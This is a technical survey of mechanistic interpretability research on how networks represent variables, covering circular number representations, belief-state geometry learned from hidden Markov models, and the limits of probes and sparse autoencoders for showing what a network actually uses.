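In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (November 2026) found that linear probes could distinguish several kinds of illegal move, including moves that would be legal if it were the other player's turn. They leave open whether the network uses this distinction. They also describe earlier work by Vafa and others, in which a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The clean results described above come mainly from networks trained on random games, which cover far more of the possible positions.

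### Adding on a circle

The researchers' variable and the network's differ by a sign in Othello, but the change of variables is larger in modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock, on which six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each number has its own token, and the tokens don't indicate which numbers are neighbours. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised these first and learned to answer the others only much later.

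The latent variables here are two integers, but the trained network turns each into points on circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network computes the sine and cosine of wa and wb and combines them using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then scores each possible answer n by

cos(w(a + b − n)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wn) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wn).

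The score is highest when n is the correct remainder. A full turn returns to the same point on the circle, so the network doesn't have to subtract 113. For a given n, cos(wn) and sin(wn) are constants, so the score is a weighted sum that the output layer can compute directly.

Take 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. Eight is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. Six is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The formulas give

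cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5
sine of the sum = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87.

That point is at 60°, which is two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which is too close for a reliable choice. The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. A number that is close to the correct answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other scores more than about 2.6.

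Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A researcher looking for a direction along which the number a increases would have missed these variables. Adding 1 to a rotates its point on each circle, so the vector that produces the change depends on the starting number.

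Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that one-layer transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers. Different training settings could also produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Correct sums alone therefore don't show which variables a network uses.

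### Circles in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers partly as points on circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three such models, including Llama 3.1 8B, add numbers below 100. They approximated the activations for a number by combining a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, a shape they call a generalised helix.

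To test whether the models use this helix, researchers gave them an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the right number's actual activations and 6.1 for an equally large set of principal components. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it probably isn't the models' only representation of numbers.

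Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence, however. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe on its embeddings predicted a number's last digit no better than chance. The probe scored 85 for the transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

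Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Bhalla and colleagues' loop for days of the week suggests that the model might have moved around a circle of twelve months instead. At layer 18, where the model combines the two numbers, its activations contain circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle of months for the answer appears only several layers later.

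When the researchers transferred the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they instead transferred activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month. The method even recovered sums from questions the model answered wrongly. For example, the model fails on "twenty months after October", but transferring its layer 18 activations into an ordinary addition prompt can still make it answer 30.

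## Beliefs about a hidden state in place of the state

A list of Othello moves determines which disc lies on every square, and two numbers determine their sum, but the input often doesn't determine the latent variable. For example, the message "great, thanks" may come from a pleased customer or a sarcastic one, and no network can tell which from those words alone. The best it can do to predict what comes next is compute the probability of each possibility. Researchers call this probability distribution a belief, a technical term that doesn't imply conviction.

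The customer's mood is a latent variable in the process that produced the text, but the network's belief about the mood is a function of the text alone. Two customers in opposite moods who type the same words therefore produce the same activations. The theorems on recovering latent variables don't apply here, because they require that the latent variable z can be determined from the input x. If the network predicts well, we should expect it to compute something like p(z | x) instead.

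### A two-state example

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is the standard model of such a process. It has a hidden state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and it emits a visible symbol at each step. Suppose the state and the symbol can each be 0 or 1. At each step, the model emits the symbol that matches its state with probability 0.8 and the other symbol with probability 0.2, and then it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols.

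Let b be the probability that the present state is 1. When a "1" arrives, Bayes's rule changes b to

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)).

When a "0" arrives, 0.8 and 0.2 trade places. The possible switch then changes b to 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b).

The belief starts at 0.5. A first "1" raises it to 0.8, and the chance of a switch then lowers it to 0.74. A second "1" would raise it to 0.592/0.644, or about 0.92, while a "0" would lower it to 0.148/0.356, or about 0.42.

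| Symbols so far | Belief that the state is 1 | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

After two 1s, the state is still 0 in about 8% of cases. A belief of 0.92 is correct even in those cases, because it is the probability given the symbols. This mismatch also makes the true state a poor label for a probe. After two symbols, the best guess is always the latest symbol, so a probe that uses only that symbol predicts the state correctly 80% of the time, exactly as often as one that uses the full belief. Researchers therefore compute the exact belief for each sequence and train the probe to predict it.

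Even then, a linear probe that finds the belief may just be reading the network's prediction of the next symbol, because the last column of the table equals 0.26 + 0.48b.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a three-state hidden Markov model called Mess3. (The residual stream is the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to.) At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its own token (A, B or C) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

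Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point towards its own corner by an amount that depends on where the point was. The beliefs reached after an A therefore form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole set of beliefs, as do those reached after a B or a C. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on, which makes the set a fractal. The researchers could draw this fractal before looking inside the network.

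They then ran every possible sequence through the trained network and fitted a linear regression from its 64 final activations, a, to the three probabilities:

belief ≈ Wa + c

The regression found a plane in activation space on which the points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20% of the data had a similar error on the remaining 80%. Shuffling which belief belonged to which sequence kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection to the input, and the regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved as the network trained.

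Mess3 has the same ambiguity as the two-state example, because its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer needs the first bit to predict the third, even though it doesn't help predict the second. Many of the 36 possible beliefs in this process give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of the beliefs correlated much more strongly with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

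The regression recovered the RRXOR beliefs only when it received the activations of all layers together. No layer receives that combined list, so this is weaker evidence for a network variable than the Mess3 result. The theory also constrains transformers less than recurrent networks, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead of carrying everything it needs forward in its state. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

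The formal definition of a belief state leaves room for this. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a function b of the past tokens is a belief state if, for every quantity f that depends on the future,

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | past tokens].

The complete list of past tokens trivially satisfies this definition, so a network that only stores its input has a belief state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows that this problem arises in practice. In small transformers trained on four-state HMMs, a linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on how clearly the tokens revealed the state. But a probe on an untrained transformer did about as well, and a probe given only the last four tokens did as well or better. The Mess3 result is less open to this objection because its fit improved with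 training.

### Approximate beliefs

Bayesian updating computes each belief from the previous one, one token at a time. Attention instead adds up contributions from all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what a one-layer transformer can do under this constraint. It can start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each token, with smaller corrections for more distant tokens.

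In the two-state example, a "1" at the latest step adds 0.3 to the starting belief of 0.5, and a "1" one step earlier adds 0.24. The sum for two 1s is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, while the true belief is 0.92. For "1, 0" the sum is 0.44, close to the true 0.42. Transformers trained on Mess3 did something similar. After attention, their activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections, and they matched the true beliefs only after the next block of neurons. A probe halfway through such a network would find a variable that differs systematically from the true belief, even though the network's final belief is nearly right.

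More training doesn't necessarily remove the remaining error. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original study, and the error of the belief probe kept falling. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts points out that a finite transformer can't express the exact beliefs, so training may converge on a nearby representation that it can.

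A small network may also not compute recursive beliefs at all. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state HMM and found that it attended mainly to a few recent tokens. Its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear prediction from the last eight tokens. When the influence of a process's past fades quickly, a window of recent tokens gives nearly the same predictions as the full belief, so good predictions don't show which one the network computes.

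Shai and colleagues conclude from their 2024 results that, to reach the lowest possible loss, a network needs about as many dimensions as the simplest model of the data has hidden states. For board games or natural language, that number exceeds the size of any residual stream. They expect networks to compress the beliefs in such cases, but do not say which information the networks would keep.

### One joint belief or several separate ones

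Keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the world saves dimensions. Suppose two copies of the two-state process run independently, and each token shows both symbols. There are four combinations of states, so a joint belief needs three free numbers, while two separate beliefs need one each. The separate beliefs contain everything in the joint one, because multiplying them gives the joint probabilities. If the probability of state 1 is 0.8 for one copy and 0.74 for the other, the probability that both are in state 1 is 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592.

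Now suppose that each token shows only whether the two symbols match. A match is no evidence about either state alone, so both separate beliefs stay at 0.5. But equal states produce a match with probability 0.68 and unequal states with probability 0.32, so after one match the states are equal with probability 0.68. An observer with the joint belief then gives another match a probability of 0.54, while one with only the separate beliefs gives it 0.5.

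Separate beliefs about the parts of a hidden state lose nothing if they start out uncorrelated and each part evolves independently of the others given the token (conditional independence). Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks take advantage of this. They ran five processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five parts. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10.

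After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, close to the 10 predicted for separate beliefs about each part and far from the 135 predicted for a joint belief. The subspaces for the parts were also nearly perpendicular. In these processes, the belief about each part corresponds one to one with the probabilities of that part's next output, so the experiment shows how the network arranges its information but not whether that information is a belief or a prediction.

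The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token is informative about all five parts and a random one about none. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are random, the beliefs about the parts become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each part loses some accuracy. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with more noise they later expanded into additional dimensions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for representing the parts separately. Another possible explanation is that separate beliefs provide most of the early improvement in prediction, and training finds the largest improvements first.

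*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to parts that influence one another. In the processes it studies, two agents with hidden states take turns, and each agent's output is the other's input. The paper proves that the beliefs about the two agents stay separate as long as the observer sees both outputs. Linear probes recovered each agent's belief from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers also replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, while leaving the other unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's original predictions and those that Bayes's rule gives for the altered beliefs, although they couldn't steer every process this way.

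When one agent's outputs were hidden in another set of processes, representing the exact belief required about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The average dimension of the transformers' activations also rose, from 16 to 27. A network can therefore represent the same two agents with separate variables or joint ones, depending on what the text records about them.

### Whether the network uses the beliefs it encodes

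Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested how the network uses the fractal. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They moved the activations within the plane found by ordinary regression, as if to change the belief, and compared the output with the correct prediction for the new belief. The output barely changed, even though the probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly.

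The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the weight on each component is

w = covariance with the belief / variance along the component.

A component along which the activations hardly vary can get a large weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, avoids the problem by adding a constant to the denominator. With a suitable penalty, the probe's error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times larger than the ordinary probe's, but steering with it worked, and the error in the resulting predictions was about 110 times smaller.

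Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on steering, so some success at steering is unsurprising. But they fitted each candidate probe only to decode beliefs, and the best one pointed in nearly the same directions as a method trained directly on interventions, so the network does seem to use the information. Since beliefs and next-token probabilities are interchangeable in Mess3, the experiment can't show that the network uses a belief about the hidden state rather than just its forecast of the next token.

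### From small processes to language models

Language models can learn to predict the output of an HMM from a long prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 HMMs, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. From then on, linear probes recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

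In two of the four families of HMMs, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities could explain. For Mess3 they didn't, as the theory predicts. The researchers also changed the encoded beliefs at the last ten letters, and in later layers this moved the models' predictions towards those that the new beliefs implied. Inserting random beliefs didn't have this effect. But every belief includes a next-token prediction, and changing that part may be what moved the models' predictions. Balcells and colleagues could alter the rest of the belief and decode the alteration in later layers, but they don't know whether it affects predictions of tokens further ahead.

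Dai and colleagues ran similar experiments but are more sceptical, arguing that language models approximate the best prediction from a limited window of recent tokens and don't update a belief step by step. For a slowly changing hidden Markov model, they could decode the exact belief from the first three layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, yet replacing all the activations at the current position in those layers failed to steer the output. Later layers presumably gathered the information again from earlier positions. In OLMo-2-1B, they could decode the belief but no replacement worked. Replacing all the activations at the last layer necessarily gives the model's own output for the sequence they came from, so this failure shows that the model predicted poorly despite having the information.

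Replacing the exact belief did steer Qwen in later layers. Of the approximate methods Dai and colleagues compared, replacing a prediction based on recent tokens had the strongest effect. But that prediction is already a set of scores for the next token, so it is closer to the output than a belief about a hidden state is. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a good enough summary of recent tokens is an approximate belief. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a model that uses only the last three to five letters.

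In ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so researchers have no exact beliefs to train a probe on. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for representations of beliefs by grouping the elements of a sparse autoencoder and checking which groups' combined activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single element does. Of 13 candidate groups, 5 passed at least one version of this test, while none of three random groups did.

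Only one of the five also did well when Levinson tried to steer the model's text with it, scoring 0.42 compared with up to 0.36 for the random groups. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, but the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary. A triangle in the activations could also represent a mixture of styles that are all present in the text, rather than uncertainty about a hidden state.

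## Structure in the activations that the network does not use

A layer's activations are a function of the input, so they inherit statistical structure from the data a researcher runs through the network. Some of that structure has no effect on the output, but probes and sparse autoencoders can still find it, because they are fitted to the activations and not to what later layers do with them. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) use this problem to criticize "activation space interpretability", which tries to explain a network by studying the activations of each layer in isolation.

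They suggest that features of the activations are those that give the shortest description of a layer's activations, in bits, and that features of the model are those that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. In this graph, each node is a feature, and an edge shows that one feature helps to compute another. A good choice of features leaves few edges and separate modules for separate tasks. Neither criterion comes with a method for finding the features.

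### Regularities in the data

In one of their four examples, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes some function of them. All the pairs in the data lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Suppose the network adds the two numbers, and y = x² in every example. If a layer stores both numbers, its activations lie on a parabola, which a flexible probe or a large dictionary can detect. But the network doesn't rely on the parabola, since it still outputs 9 when given (2, 7), which is not on it.

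Real data contains far more regularities than a finite network can learn to exploit. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore think that fully explaining a network's activations could be much harder than fully explaining the network.

The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a similar case for language models, in which someone trains a model on a corpus without Wikipedia and then trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder's dictionary will probably have an element for Wikipedia's citation format, even though the model never learned a direction for it. Training the autoencoder on the model's own training data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a concept can be common in that data without the model using it. The post proposes testing whether a researcher can, without looking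 at the dataset, tell five real dictionary elements from five invented ones with similar properties.

### Dictionaries that divide the activations differently

Even when the network uses a variable, a dictionary may divide it differently than the network does. Suppose some activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 elements can approximate the curve with 500 short segments, while the network computes with only 100 directions. These directions follow most of the curve more coarsely than the segments do, but they could follow a few crucial stretches more finely. Which stretches are crucial depends on the later layers, about which the autoencoder has no information. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that an autoencoder trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer splits the position of a token into many such segments. Their result does not show that the network divides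 position differently.

Another of their examples has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with elements for blue, red, square and circle needs two active elements per object, but a dictionary with one element for each kind of object needs only one. Training favours these composite elements because they are sparser, even though the separate elements give a simpler causal graph. If one later component reads colour and another reads shape, the separate elements need four edges in total, while the composites need eight because each must connect to both components.

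*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the toy model of superposition. The network stored four variables in two dimensions, and each example combined one variable from each of two pairs. Although the network had to return every variable separately, the autoencoders mostly learned the combinations. A commenter on the post objected that the two active variables always had the same strength in the first dataset, so the combinations were the natural units, and one of the researchers agreed.

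In the second dataset the strengths varied independently, and the sparsity penalty explains the result. If the strengths a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate elements have a penalty of λ(a + b), which averages λ. Elements that point along the diagonals between the variables have a penalty of λ√2 times the larger of a and b, which averages about 0.94λ. The composites therefore have a slightly lower penalty on average.

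Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of the examples contained only one variable. By the same arithmetic, separate elements should now have the lower average penalty, 0.63λ against 0.77λ. The autoencoders found them more often, but not reliably, which suggests that the optimisation was also a problem.

Separate elements are sometimes sparser than composites. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe two groups of nine variables, with three active in each group at a time. Six elements are active if each variable has its own element, but nine are active if each element represents a pair of variables, one from each group. An autoencoder would learn the separate elements, but the network might be using the composites. The sparsest description of a layer therefore doesn't show which variables later layers read.

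### By-products of a computation

Computing one useful quantity can also create structure that no later layer uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. Moving the activations in any of the nine directions perpendicular to the vector of output weights leaves the output unchanged.

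A version with three neurons is small enough to work through:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

The output is exactly x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and close to x² in between. For x = 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 9. If an experimenter changes the activations to (5, 1, 1), the output is still 5 + 2·1 + 2·1 = 9.

The direction that matters for the output is (1, 2, 2). If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, principal component analysis returns a first direction proportional to (1, 0.77, 0.28), which is 37° away. This direction accounts for 96% of the variance, but it gives the most weight to the neuron with the smallest weight in the output.

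Anyone can read the right direction from the output weights of such a small network, so Chughtai and Bushnaq also describe a more realistic one. A layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, so each neuron helps compute about 20 functions. Every function has its own ten-dimensional space, in which later layers perhaps use only one direction. Because the activations cluster around these spaces, a dictionary trained on the layer would probably contain many elements that seem to relate to particular functions, even if few of them matched a direction that later layers use.

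Real networks also have directions that cannot affect the output. One example is the part of a ResNet-50's last layer outside the span of its label differences. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in their small network with an easy and a hard answer, all but two dimensions of the layer before the outputs are irrelevant to behaviour. A probe can still read information from any of these irrelevant dimensions.

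### Replies to the argument

Several readers of the post accepted the examples but thought the conclusion too pessimistic. For regularities like the parabola, they suggested testing whether intervening on the supposed feature changes the output as expected. Participants in the discussion also noted that this test is limited, because researchers may not know what the correct output would be after the change, and because a direction that is merely close to one the network uses would also seem to work.

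One reader defended composite elements, arguing that it would be valuable to know that a network represents red things and square things, even if the dictionary combines them differently from the network. The influence of "red" on later layers can be recovered by combining the influences of "red square" and "red circle". The authors replied that the same defence would apply to single neurons, which describe the activations perfectly and can be combined to build any direction. In their view, the whole task is to work out the right combinations from the later computations. The reader answered that people understand "red square" far more easily than a list of neuron values.

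I think both sides have a point, because they want different things from a dictionary. Composites may be good enough for learning which concepts a network distinguishes. They are riskier for predicting what the network will do with a new combination that has no element in the dictionary, such as a red triangle.

Other replies recommended methods that use more than one layer. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, a crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, and an end-to-end sparse autoencoder is trained to preserve the network's final output. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider such methods a step in the right direction but doubt that the current versions are enough. They agree with a reader who pointed out that if a layer only rotates its input, a parabola in the input remains a parabola in the output, and a transcoder or crosscoder would divide it into segments as an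 ordinary autoencoder does.

Chughtai and Bushnaq also suggest decomposing the weights, which determine everything the network does with its activations. One reader objected that the weights of a classifier that separates A from B don't reveal what A and B are. The same weights could be safe for one kind of data and dangerous for another. The weights determine which variables the network computes with (the vehicles), but researchers also need the data to learn what those variables stand for (their content).

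The paper acknowledges that its examples are not conclusive. The Othello experiments are a good counterexample to the strongest reading of its argument, since probes fitted to single layers found directions for "mine" and "yours", and interventions then showed that the network uses them.

### How much of the result comes from the probe

A probe may also learn part of the task itself, because it is trained on labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, their control task gives each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the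 real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in its context.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

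The large nonlinear probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo encodes grammar. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer and use it as a shortcut to the word's part of speech.

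*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which probes a model with a prompt, reached 74.48% on random labels and so seemed unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The activations contain each word's identity, which determines its random label. A control task therefore measures how easily a probe can turn word identity into labels. Even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses parts of speech.

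*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to newer models. It trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would help the model when transferred into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so position alone can't explain their success. The average gap in AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

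### Properties that the task makes irrelevant

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested directly whether networks encode properties that their task does not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built similar training sets in which both subjects were singular, or both objects were. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally large samples of the full dataset, then probed both groups of networks for the property that had been held constant.

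The table gives the results for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property and initial word vectors | Property varied in training | Property held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number, pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number, pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense, random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
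| Subject number, random | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number, random | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property fixed made almost no difference to accuracy. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which already reflect grammar. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. The automatic labels for tense matched the benchmark's own labels for only 89% of sentences, so the filtering probably missed a few present-tense sentences. These are unlikely to explain scores that are nearly identical for all three properties.

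Ravichander and colleagues removed this doubt with an artificial task. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it far more often than chance. Networks with fewer dimensions encoded it less well, which suggests that spare capacity allows networks to encode irrelevant information.

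Training removes some of the information a task doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours independently, and trained vision networks to classify one of the three properties. After training, the other two were harder to decode than before, but still decodable above chance. One reason removal is incomplete is that a direction with no effect on the output has no effect on the error either, so there is little pressure to remove it.

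A probe's accuracy on a property is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on that property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study that removed properties from a model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. Probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

### Evidence from larger language models

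A probe may succeed even if no network has processed the input. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes on Llama-2 could predict where a place is and when a historical figure lived. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. The average vector of the words in a name predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and a person's year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

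Llama-2 scored considerably higher, up to 0.91. But fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people who share a name, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death. The models outperformed word vectors mostly by choosing the right country or century more often. Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone can't distinguish a map or timeline in the network from associations between words, but does not address evidence from interventions.

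*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes information that is already available from information that a model assembles to answer a question. In every model tested, linear probes could recover properties of a word's spelling from its own tokens, largely from the input embeddings. This signal changed little with model size. When the prompt included a question about the spelling, a second signal appeared in later layers at the position of the answer, and only this second signal grew with model size. A researcher who probed only the word itself could mistake the contents of its embedding for something the model had computed.

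Models can also give a wrong answer when the right one is decodable from their activations. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases that the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Only the readout comes after the final layer, so in these cases the readout did not turn the information into the correct answer.

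Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what affects the output. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, and told the model to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the elements of a sparse autoencoder by how closely their directions matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The top 200 elements in each ranking shared only 22, though chance would give about 2.

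Removing shared elements changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing elements that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random elements changed 1%. The contrast was weaker when the elements were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). So the network made some use of the elements that matched only the probe, but they affected the answers much less than their match with the probe suggested.

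### What decodability limits

Decodability does place a limit on what a network could use. The rule that processing cannot add information also applies to the later layers. If h is all the activations they receive, including those at other tokens, then for any property Z

I(Z; output) ≤ I(Z; h).

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a perfect probe shows that h contains the full bit of information about species, but the output may contain all of it, part of it or none. Even if the output contains the full bit, the network may have computed the output from fur texture rather than species.

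If h contained no information about Z, the network could not use Z at that point. But a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since a better probe might find it. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step of the computation depends on the hidden values, but the encryption is designed to keep anyone without the key from reading them. A system can therefore compute with a variable that no ordinary probe would find. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, though, and Lampinen and colleagues think similar efficiency constraints may push trained networks towards simpler encodings.

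## What sparse autoencoders recover in practice

An autoencoder may have an element that activates on DNA sequences because the text contains DNA, because the network has learned to recognise DNA, or because the sparsity penalty favours one way of dividing the activations over another. To separate these influences, researchers have changed the network's weights, the autoencoder's random starting point or the text, one at a time, while keeping everything else the same.

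### A network with shuffled weights

In their study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues raised the concern that an intriguing element might only reflect a correlation in the text that survives into the activations. As a control, they randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations. Shuffling keeps the individual weights but destroys the arrangement that training gave them.

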